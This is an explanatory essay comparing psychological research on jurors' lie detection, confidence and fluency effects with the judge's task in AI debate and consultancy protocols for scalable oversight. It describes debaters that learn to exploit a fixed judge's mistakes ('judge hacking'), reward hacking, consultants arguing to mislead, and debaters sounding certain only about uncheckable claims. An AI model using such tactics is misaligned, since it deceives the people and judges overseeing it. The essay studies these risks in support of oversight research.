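# What jury research on detecting deceptive testimony implies for AI debate protocols

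## What AI debate asks of its judge, and how that compares with a juror's task

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Jurors have a similar task. They hear conflicting accounts of events they did not see, sometimes from experts in fields they have never studied, and must decide what to believe. Psychologists have measured how well lay people detect lies, what sways them and which courtroom procedures help. How much of this research applies to AI debate depends on how similar the two tasks are.

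Debate responds to a weakness in how developers train AI systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works only as well as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers as long as they look right. The concern has grown as AI systems have become more capable. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) notes that these systems now solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, and lists the limited expertise of human checkers among the main bottlenecks in supervision. Researchers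 call the general problem scalable oversight.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
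5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debaters learn by playing this game many times against copies of themselves, much as programs have learned to play Go. After training, the process can stop at step 2, and the user can take the answer without a debate.

Some of the changes later researchers made to debate alter what the judge has to do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) assigns the two debaters opposite answers and has them write their speeches simultaneously in each of three rounds, so neither can reply until the next round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before responding and also gets the last word.

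*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) gives the judge a more active part. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge can question the debaters and decides when to stop. The judge also reports a probability instead of a bare verdict, and scores log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rule penalises overconfidence heavily. Ignoring the second term, a judge who puts 90 per cent on the right answer loses about 0.15 points, while one who puts 90 per cent on the wrong answer loses about 3.3.

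*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version meant for training in which nobody assigns answers. One system solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

Many experiments use a story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Suppose the question is why a ship's navigator switches off the radio. One debater answers that she wants to hide a fuel shortage from the crew, and the other that she wants to avoid an order to turn back. The first debater quotes a line in which she glances at the fuel gauge and reaches for the switch. Software confirms that the quotation is genuine, and the fuel answer looks right. The second debater then quotes an earlier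 line in which the captain reads the gauge aloud to everyone on board, so the crew already knows about the shortage. The first debater can try to explain this away, but needs a supporting passage, and the opponent knows whether one exists. The judge only has to weigh the two quotations against each other. If the first debater had spoken alone, the judge would have accepted the wrong answer on the basis of a genuine quotation.

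Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry. It stands in for the real problem, in which the AI system would both know more than its judge and reason better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less skilled than they are.

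### Consultancy

To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time, as would a judge who guesses in a debate. They also double the consultant's length limit so that each round contains about as much argument as a round of debate.

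Michael and colleagues intend consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the system tries to mislead whenever its answer is wrong. Ordinary systems are presumably wrong less often and do not always mean to mislead. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use because the system argues for the answer it would itself have given. Its errors then fall on the questions it finds hard, which may well be hard for its judge too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

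### The assumption that honesty wins

The proposal rests on one claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone). They treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

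Optimism about AI debate comes partly from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose a judge *H* can perform only quick checks. Alone, the judge can settle a question *q* only if the quick check *H*(*q*) settles it. If one system may offer a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which ask whether any evidence passes the check. If an opponent may then choose any reply *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which ask whether any evidence survives every reply. With enough alternating turns, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is thought to include problems that no quick check can settle.

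A short debate can settle a question that would otherwise take a very long proof, because the opponent points the judge to the error. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many primes there are below some enormous number. One states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the other says which half is miscounted. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

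The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs in the final check. People err, and Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questions whether the assumption holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

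Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that whether debate works depends partly on how people reason, which machine learning research alone cannot settle. They picture debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. If judges give up a bias once someone exposes it, debate improves their answers, but if they welcome arguments that flatter the bias, debaters learn to supply those arguments and the answers get worse. Debate may therefore work only above some threshold of judging ability, though Irving and Askell call this an intuition and do not know whether people are above it.

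They proposed to find out without waiting for better AI, by having people play all three roles. Such an experiment tests whether the winning strategy is honest for a particular task and judge. If the debaters are unpractised, honesty could easily win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. The experimenters must also know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. Whether the winning strategy is honest has remained an open question since. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, lists four claims that someone would have to establish before relying on a system trained this way, including that success at debate implies the system is mostly honest.

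### The juror's task and how psychologists study it

A juror has more to do than a debate judge. Jurors hear witnesses testify and answer questions from opposing lawyers, then listen to the lawyers' speeches, which are not evidence. The trial judge explains the law to them, and they deliberate together. In a criminal trial, the standard of proof also deliberately favors the defendant, so a juror who thinks the prosecution's account is more likely but still has a reasonable doubt must acquit. The judge of an AI debate usually just picks the answer that seems more likely to be right.

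Most of the relevant evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In a lie-detection experiment, researchers ask some people to tell the truth and others to lie, for example about an opinion or something they have just done, and show the recordings to observers, who judge whether each person is lying. Because the researchers arranged the lies, they know which judgments are correct. Usually half the messages are lies, so guessing gets about 50 per cent right. The design also lets researchers separate discrimination, the ability to tell true messages from false ones, from a general leaning such as truth bias, a tendency to believe more messages than are true.

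Mock trials are more like a courtroom, with mock jurors reading or watching a simulated case and giving a verdict. Researchers change one thing between groups, such as how confident a witness sounds, and compare the verdicts. The defendant is invented, so there is usually no correct verdict. A difference between the groups therefore shows that confidence persuades jurors, but not whether it makes their judgement better or worse. Some researchers get round this by including evidence of known quality, such as an expert's study that lacks a control group, and checking whether mock jurors give it less weight than a sound study.

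AI debate experiments combine features of both designs, since they have a known answer and two sides. The lie-detection experiment resembles a consultancy in which the judge cannot ask questions.

### Falsehood and insincerity

A statement is insincere if the speaker does not believe it, and false if it does not match the facts. An eyewitness who confidently picks out the wrong man is sincere but wrong. Lie-detection experiments tend not to separate insincerity from falsehood, because the speakers know the facts and lie when told to. Each lie is therefore both insincere and false, and an observer can detect it by noticing either.

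The judge of an AI debate has to detect falsehood. Two copies of one model told to defend opposite answers are equally sincere or insincere, whatever those words mean for a language model, even though one of the answers is true. Irving and Askell argue that misleading behaviour need not be intentional deception, since a system that learns from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer. Such a system could mislead a judge while having nothing to conceal. Being good or bad at noticing when people are hiding something is therefore weak evidence of being good or bad at judging debates.

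### Differences on which transfer depends

A lying witness usually knows the truth and has to suppress it. Nerves, hesitation and the effort of keeping a story straight all depend on that knowledge. A debater assigned the false answer may have nothing to suppress. It resembles a lawyer more than a witness, although unlike a lawyer it also gives evidence. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues instead let debaters choose their answers, and they contrast this with legal argument, where an advocate may be stuck with a bad case. Current models may still reveal that they are arguing for a false answer, because their developers trained them to be honest. Kenton and colleagues caution that this training may handicap whichever debater has the false answer in their 2024 experiments. A system without that training might show no such weakness.

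Observers in lie-detection experiments mostly judge one message at a time, whereas a debate judge with two contradictory answers knows that at least one is wrong, so truth bias cannot lead the judge to accept both. Comparing the answers should help a little, even before any rebuttal. Under the standard signal detection model, if the two impressions are independent, an unbiased judge who is right about 60 per cent of single messages would pick the true one from about 64 per cent of pairs. Rebuttal could raise that figure, or lower it if the liar is the better debater. Courts also have two sides, though they are often unequal. Michael and colleagues cite critics of adversarial litigation who complain that outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and that American prosecutors have more money and better access to police and forensic laboratories. Using the same AI model on both sides of a debate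 removes much of that inequality.

Jurors watch and listen to witnesses, while debate judges usually read the arguments. Researchers have tried to keep debates in writing because a human debater's demeanour could reveal the liar through cues that no AI system would reproduce. Irving and Askell note that in one image game, a judge could ask both players to name as many details of a hidden picture as they can in 15 seconds, and the liar would struggle to keep up. For the same reason, Michael and colleagues hide how long each debater takes to write. Jury findings about demeanour therefore have little relevance to written debate, but findings about wording, such as the effect of sounding certain, might still apply.

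Most witnesses report what they remember, and often there is no record to check it against. Debate is of little use in such cases. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that both debaters saw but the judge will never see. Neither debater can prove how it landed. Courts have to decide cases like this anyway. Debate is more promising for questions that break down into checkable pieces, but the judge may not understand the pieces, which is seldom a problem with an alibi. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles for this reason, including whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The closest match in jury research is therefore work on expert testimony rather than studies of ordinary witnesses.

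A witness faces a particular jury once, perhaps after some coaching from a lawyer, while a debater in training may face the same judge thousands of times. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model stays fixed while the debaters learn from its votes, so they can learn to exploit any mistake it makes regularly. Researchers call this judge hacking. The opposing debater is also learning, and may learn to expose the exploit. Jury studies measure how often people go wrong when nobody has searched systematically for their mistakes. A bias that changes few verdicts in court could decide most debates once a debater has found it.

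## How well people detect lies, and why they do so poorly

People do only slightly better than a coin toss at judging whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 speakers. The judges did not know the speakers, had no special training and used no equipment such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. On average, judges classified 54 per cent of messages correctly, recognising 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

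This result changes little from study to study. Average accuracy ranged from 31 to 73 per cent across 292 groups of judges, but the extreme scores come mostly from small studies, where luck has more influence. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points.

Truth bias explains why judges classify truths more accurately than lies. The judges called about 56 per cent of messages true, although in most studies only half were. A trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong without being better at telling them apart. Researchers therefore also report *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination separately from bias. It is the difference between how honest truths and lies seem on average, divided by the spread of those impressions. A judge who cannot tell the two apart has a *d′* of 0, and an unbiased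 judge who is right 84 per cent of the time has a *d′* of 2. The average in Bond and DePaulo's data is 0.24. In studies where judges got more lies right, they tended to get fewer truths right (*r* = −.53), so the studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they discriminated.

Professional experience does not seem to help. In 19 of the studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, trial judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better or worse than people without that experience at judging the same messages. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, a 2008 paper by the same two researchers, found almost no variation in ability between individuals after correcting for luck. People differed more in how trusting they were, and judgments depended most on how credible the speaker seemed, lying or not. Anyone recruiting judges for AI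 debates would therefore gain little by looking for talented lie detectors, though they might gain by looking for people who know the subject under debate.

Judges also have little idea when they are right. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 groups of judges and found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy, which is not significantly different from zero. Judges felt more confident when they believed a message, whether or not it was true. In some debate experiments, such as those by Michael and colleagues, judges report a probability. If debate judges knew as little about their own accuracy as these judges did, they would learn from the scoring rule to stay close to 50 per cent, and discarding the verdicts they felt unsure about would not improve the results.

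Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50 per cent even in studies of murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. They cite these studies in reply to critics who object that laboratory lies are trivial. In direct comparisons, lies are slightly easier to detect when speakers have a reason to want to be believed, but this difference disappears across the wider literature. On video, motivated speakers look less honest even when they are telling the truth.

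Bond and DePaulo have a different reservation, which matters more for debate. In the experiments, judges must decide on the spot, without gathering more information. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention how the liar behaved when telling it. They say the discovery took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or another person. A debate can give its judge some of this information straight away, because the opponent has a reason to look for and present contrary evidence.

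### How the proportion of lies changes the result

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies. If only 10 per cent of statements were lies, a judge with average accuracy, who correctly identifies 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies, would get 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47, or about 60 per cent, right. A judge who believed everyone would get 90 per cent right. In every 100 statements, the first judge would catch nearly half of the 10 lies, but would also disbelieve about 35 of the 90 honest statements. Only about five of the 40 or so statements this judge called lies would be lies.

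At these rates, judging each statement separately is more accurate than believing everybody only if more than about 45 per cent of statements are lies, and more accurate than believing nobody only if fewer than about 54 per cent are. The usual experiment falls within this narrow range. The calculation assumes that judges stay equally suspicious however common lying is, which is only roughly true. Bond and DePaulo point out that people have some idea of where to expect lies, and that liars will choose trusting targets if they can. Still, when experimenters varied the proportion of truths, accuracy rose linearly with it, as the calculation predicts.

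Researchers disagree about why people lean towards belief. According to truth-default theory, people take what they hear as honest without considering the alternative, unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works because most communication is honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses the theory to reanalyse Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect (higher accuracy for truths than for lies) and the consequences of the customary 50–50 split between truths and lies. If the theory is right, the 54 per cent average partly reflects that split, and no single figure describes how accurate people are in ordinary life.

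Street argues that people make an informed guess when the signs in front of them are weak, rather than falling back on a default. They guess "true" because most statements are true, and their guess should change when what they know about the situation changes. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson tested the effect of such expectations by telling people that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the speakers would be truthful. They recorded people's judgements moment by moment as each speaker talked, and found that these beliefs influenced the judgements early on.

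Both theories suggest that truth bias will do little harm in a debate between opposite answers, because the judge knows that one answer is wrong. On the first theory, this gives the judge a reason for suspicion, and on the second, it sets the base rate of wrong answers at one half. Consultancy offers less protection. Bond and DePaulo found that people who talked with the speaker called 65 per cent of messages true, compared with 56 per cent among onlookers, though controlled comparisons showed no significant difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people dislike implying that a conversation partner is a liar. People may not feel this reluctance towards a chatbot, but if they do, a judge who questions a consultant directly may be more trusting than the single-message experiments imply.

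The proportion of wrong answers also affects how to read a score in open consultancy. If the system chooses the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will score 90 per cent but catch none of its errors.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

There are two main explanations for why people detect lies so poorly. One is that they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact. Levine (2018) describes an industry that sells training in reading such signs. The other explanation is that liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly that there is little to notice.

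Most of the evidence on how liars behave comes from *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003), which examined 158 possible signs of lying across 120 studies. According to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), nearly 75 per cent of the signs had no relation to lying, and most of the others had only a weak one. Looking away, fidgeting and blushing did not distinguish liars from truth-tellers. Liars tended to have higher-pitched voices and wider pupils, and to tell shorter, less detailed and somewhat less plausible stories.

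This shows that good cues are scarce, but not which explanation accounts for the errors. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations with a lens model, which compares the cues associated with being judged a liar to those associated with actually lying. They did not rely on people to report which cues they used, because people often do not know. In the table below, a positive number means that speakers who show more of the cue are more likely to be lying, or to be judged liars.

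| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Plausibility | −.11 | −.47 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | .19 | .49 |
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

Eye contact has only a small effect on people's judgements of who is lying, despite what they say in surveys. They rely more on detail, plausibility and consistency, which carry some information, but less than people's reliance on them would justify. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation with lying was .09, and with being judged a liar .25. The two sets of correlations were still similar (*r* = .59), and among the cues whose two correlations differed significantly, Hartwig and Bond found none that people clearly interpreted in the wrong direction. Apparent competence is the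 worst mismatch in the table, although its correlation with actual lying is based on only 90 speakers.

The lens model then breaks accuracy down into three parts:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict judgements) × (how closely the two predictions match)

In Hartwig and Bond's figures, accuracy is .21, the product of .36, .63 and .93. The first factor reflects how strongly the cues are related to lying, and the last reflects how well people choose which cues to rely on. Raising the last factor to 1 would lift accuracy only to .23, while doubling the first would double accuracy. The main limit is therefore the weakness of the cues, rather than people's reliance on the wrong ones.

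The .93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond calculated it rather than measuring it. They divided the accuracy found in earlier studies by the product of the other two numbers, assuming that errors in predicting lies were unrelated to errors in predicting judgements. When they allowed for the small correlation between such errors found in other fields, the match fell to between .73 and .86. Using the medians from the same studies (.46 and .61) instead of the weighted averages would give about .75. With these lower values, badly chosen cues could explain more of the poor accuracy, but the first number is still the smallest of the three.

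Judges could also improve by using the cues consistently, which they do not do now. Their accuracy would then rise from .21 to about .33. This fits the results of nine studies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used written statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. People who judged intuitively performed at chance, while those told to consider only how detailed the account was could consistently tell lies from truths. Few people would arrive at this rule unaided. When Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people about detail, 35 per cent said liars give less of it and 37 per cent said they give more.

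Teaching people a list of valid cues has had little effect, which makes sense if they already use roughly the right ones. Hartwig and Bond conclude that it is better to change the situation so that liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for example by changing how an interviewer asks questions. Debate is similarly meant to make a false answer look worse by having an opponent attack it, without changing the judge's abilities.

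### Demeanour in court

Courts have long assumed that jurors can detect lies, though these experiments suggest otherwise. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), which upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, the US Supreme Court repeated a statement from 1891 that "natural intelligence" and experience of other people equip jurors to judge credibility. Bond and DePaulo quote a model instruction that tells American jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

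Denault (2020), in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, gives examples of trial judges making the same assumption. In a 2019 Canadian case, the judge gave little weight to a man's testimony partly because he coughed, fidgeted, scratched his neck and at times seemed nervous. Appeal courts rarely review assessments of credibility because they did not see and hear the witness, so such mistakes are hard to correct and trial judges seldom learn of them.

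The assumption has practical consequences for witnesses who cover their faces. In *R v NS* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a woman could wear a niqab, which leaves only the eyes visible, while testifying that two relatives had sexually assaulted her. The majority held that a trial judge may sometimes order a witness to remove it, partly because they thought that seeing a witness's face helps in assessing credibility. *Less Is More?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) tested that view in two experiments in which women lied or told the truth with their faces covered, with only their hair covered, or with no veil. Observers detected lies better when the women wore either kind of veil than when they wore none. Two experiments are not enough to show that veils help, but these do not support the idea that veils make lies harder to detect.

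People detect lies about as well from a transcript as from video with sound. Bond and DePaulo found that people did worst with silent video, at about 50.5 per cent accuracy, and that results for transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound did not differ significantly. Bogaard and colleagues gave people statements about upsetting events in one of the last three forms and also found no difference. Their participants accepted 59 per cent of the truths and detected 38 per cent of the lies, which means they believed lies slightly more often than truths.

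All of these studies involve deliberate lies. A mistaken witness is closer to an AI debater, which may argue for a false answer without hiding anything. Raver, Lindholm and Alm (2025), in *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments*, showed people a film of a violent assault and then interviewed them about it. They coded 680 statements by 36 of these honest witnesses for 12 kinds of behaviour, including smiling, fidgeting and looking away. None was statistically significantly related to whether a statement was correct, though the sample was too small to exclude moderate effects. Hand gestures accompanying speech were less common in native speakers' incorrect statements, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of behaviours tested.

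These behaviours did not predict how credible observers found the witnesses either, which is further evidence that people rely on body language less than they claim. Observers did rate witnesses speaking a second language as less credible, although an earlier analysis had found their testimony equally accurate.

These findings undermine the idea that watching someone testify gives jurors much extra information about whether the testimony is true. They don't show that juries usually reach the wrong verdict, because jurors can also compare testimony with documents, physical evidence and what other witnesses say.

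### Choosing between a liar and a truth-teller

We can use signal detection theory to estimate how much people who discriminate this poorly would gain by comparing two speakers. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data classified 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths as lies. These percentages correspond to −0.08 and −0.28 on a standard normal scale, so *d′*, the difference between them, is about 0.20.

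Now suppose a judge meets one liar and one truth-teller and picks whoever seems more honest. On average the truth-teller makes the better impression, by 0.20. Each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The judge chooses correctly whenever the difference favours the truth-teller:

P(correct) = Φ(*d′*/√2) = Φ(0.20/1.41) ≈ 0.56

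Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The judge would be right about 56 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent with Bond and DePaulo's average *d′* of 0.24. An unbiased judge equally able to tell lies from truths would get 54 per cent of single messages right. Comparing speakers therefore removes truth bias but adds only two or three percentage points of accuracy, because the judge still has the same weak evidence about each speaker.

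The estimate assumes that the judge's impressions of the two speakers are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and that the judge has no preference for the first or second speaker. It also assumes that neither speaker responds to the other, although debaters do. If something affects both impressions alike, such as a subject on which everyone sounds nervous, comparing the speakers cancels it out and accuracy is higher. With a correlation of .5 between the impressions, accuracy would be about 58 per cent. If one speaker's good impression makes the other look worse, the correlation is negative, and at −.5 accuracy would be about 55 per cent.

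There is little direct evidence on such choices. Bond and DePaulo found only four groups of judges who had to choose between a lie and a truth, both told by the same speaker. They analysed these groups together with others that had some previous exposure to the speaker. In controlled comparisons, judges with such exposure were right 56 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for judges without it. This small advantage is in the expected direction, but the comparisons did not test a choice between two different people.

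The 56 per cent figure is a useful baseline for AI debate. If judges in a debate are right 80 per cent of the time, their *d′* under the same model is about 1.2, six times what people achieve from a stranger's manner and uncontested story. Comparing two speakers cannot explain an improvement of that size. It would have to come from the content of the debate, such as a quotation that contradicts one answer or an error that the opponent points out and the judge can check, or from the handicap that honesty training may place on the debater with the false answer. Content can also lower accuracy, because a debater that argues well for a false answer could push judges below 56 per cent, or even below chance.

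### What remains in written AI debate

The judge of a written debate cannot see the debaters' faces or hear their voices. The comparisons between transcripts and recordings suggest that this puts the judge at very little disadvantage. It may even help slightly, since Bond and DePaulo found that people believed transcripts less readily than video with sound. However, only five comparisons support that finding, and Bogaard and colleagues did not find the same.

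The verbal cues remain, but the usual explanations for them concern human memory and emotion. People who describe something they lived through can draw on what they saw, heard and felt, while liars have to invent these details and keep them consistent. Liars may also know less about their subject, care less about the claim, or stay vague to avoid being disproved. These explanations do not clearly apply to two copies of a language model that argue for opposite answers. Neither copy remembers the event, and both can easily produce fluent, specific detail. Researchers have not established that the human signs of lying have any counterpart in text written by AI systems.

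Detail can still be useful evidence in a debate if the judge can check it. In the experiments where debaters quote from a hidden story, the debater with the true answer will often have more genuine passages to choose from. This advantage comes from the story's contents, not from the psychology of lying, and it would disappear if the judge rewarded detail without checking it. The participants in Verschuere and colleagues' studies did well by relying on detail because the speakers had no chance to learn the rule. A debater trained against a judge who used the same rule would learn to supply more detail, whichever answer it was defending.

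## How confidence, fluency and complexity sway verdicts

The judge of a written debate can tell how certain the debaters sound, how smoothly they write and how technical their arguments are, even without seeing their faces or hearing their voices. All three affect how believable people find a witness, and a debater can change any of them without changing its answer.

### Confident eyewitnesses

The best-known evidence on confidence comes from a simulated robbery trial. In *Juror Decision Making in Eyewitness Identification Cases* (Cutler, Penrod and Stuve, 1988), 321 students watched a videotape of a liquor-store clerk identifying the defendant as the man who robbed her. The researchers varied ten facts between versions, such as whether a cap hid the robber's hair, whether he showed his gun, and whether the other people in the line-up looked like him. They also had the clerk say she was either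 80 or 100 per cent sure of her identification. *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes a repeat of the experiment with 129 experienced or eligible jurors. Across the two groups, 51 per cent of mock jurors convicted when the clerk was completely sure and 37 per cent when she was 80 per cent sure. Nothing else the researchers varied reliably affected verdicts.

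Mock jurors generally recalled the witnessing conditions with over 90 per cent accuracy, and the lawyers stressed those conditions in their closing speeches, so poor memory does not explain why jurors did not use them to judge the identification. The experienced jurors even put the chance that the identification was correct higher when the robber displayed his gun (66 per cent) than when he hid it (54 per cent), although witnesses tend to remember a face less well when they have seen a weapon.

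The clerk's confidence had a modest effect on mock jurors. On average, they thought the identification 67 per cent likely to be correct when she was certain and 60 per cent likely when she was less certain. Penrod and Cutler still call this effect disproportionate, because jurors ignored better evidence and because 35 tests of the link between eyewitnesses' confidence and their accuracy had found an average correlation of only .25. In an earlier experiment, confidence accounted for half the variation in whether jurors believed a witness, but experiments of that kind varied only one or two facts, so jurors had little else to respond to.

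### When eyewitness confidence is informative

American courts used to encourage jurors to consider a witness's certainty. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the US Supreme Court included it among the signs of a reliable identification. As psychologists reported that certainty was only weakly correlated with accuracy, some courts changed their approach. In 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider certainty. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that such a blanket rule discards useful evidence.

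They distinguish the confidence a witness expresses when first identifying someone from the confidence the same witness expresses at trial. The first can be a good guide if the line-up is fair, the officer running it does not influence the witness, and someone records the witness's confidence immediately. Wixted and Wells also argue that a correlation is the wrong way to measure the relationship. A court wants to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right when they pick the suspect. Witnesses who pick a "filler", someone the police know to be innocent, do not matter for this purpose because nobody prosecutes fillers. Accuracy at each level of confidence is therefore

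guilty suspects identified / (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

Wixted and Wells applied this measure to three older experiments in which the average correlation was just .37. When witnesses were most confident, 97.0 per cent of the suspects they picked were guilty, compared with 61.4 per cent when they were least confident. The culprit was in half the line-ups in two of the experiments and about two-thirds in the other. Police line-ups may contain the culprit less often, which would lower both percentages, but confident witnesses would still be right much more often than hesitant ones.

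Confidence at trial is less reliable because other people may have raised it by then. Jennifer Thompson hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton, saying "I think this is the guy". She became increasingly sure after the police told her she had chosen well, and she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In a review of such exonerations cited by Wixted and Wells, Garrett found that all the mistaken witnesses were confident in court, although most had been unsure at first.

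An AI debater's confidence is more like Thompson's confidence at trial than her first reaction to the photographs, because the debater already has an answer to defend and a reason to sound sure when it chooses its words.

### Experts, and confident witnesses who make mistakes

More confidence does not always make an expert witness more persuasive. For *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) filmed an actor playing an expert who testifies that a convicted murderer is likely to be violent again. In the nervous version, his voice quivers and he stumbles over his words. In the moderately confident version, he speaks steadily and says he is "reasonably certain". In the most confident version, he speaks loudly and fast, leans forward and says he is "certain". The researchers analysed ratings from 299 students, leaving out those who would never impose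 a death sentence. The students rated the moderately confident expert the most credible, the most confident one slightly lower, and the nervous one far lower than both.

Students rated the two more assured experts as about equally confident and knowledgeable, but liked and trusted the loud, fast one less. Cramer and colleagues suggest he came across as cocky. The researchers changed his voice, pace, posture and words together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the word "certain", which is the only part a written debate would preserve.

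People also judge confidence differently once they can compare it with a speaker's record. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure about the mistaken statement. In one of the experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, people at first believed a confident witness to a car accident more than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

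These people were judging calibration, meaning how well a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same in two experiments where people chose between opposing witnesses, a setup closer to debate than most jury research. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Participants treated confidence as a good sign only until they had evidence about whether it was justified. People seem to learn this as they grow up, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that children of five and six did not penalize badly calibrated speakers.

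This is encouraging for debate, because a debater should lose credibility on its other claims when an opponent exposes a confident claim as wrong. But the judge has to recognise the mistake. The researchers in the car accident experiment told people that the witnesses were wrong, whereas in a debate the opponent says so and the debater can deny it. A debater could also learn to sound certain only about claims that the judge can't check.

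### Fluent speech

Courts sometimes treat hesitation as a sign of unreliability. Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, quote a 2016 Canadian ruling in which the court considers whether a witness was candid or "evasive, strategic, hesitant, or biased".

In the 1970s, Erickson, O'Barr and colleagues studied how jurors respond to "powerless" speech, which contains many hedges, hesitations and needless intensifiers, and "powerful" speech, which contains few. As Cramer and colleagues summarise O'Barr's results, mock jurors found witnesses who used powerful speech more convincing, truthful, competent, intelligent and trustworthy, whether the witness was a man or a woman. Hedges and intensifiers remain in a transcript, so this finding could apply to written debate. It overlaps with the findings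 on confidence, since a hedge such as "I think" can be a habit of speech or an honest admission of doubt.

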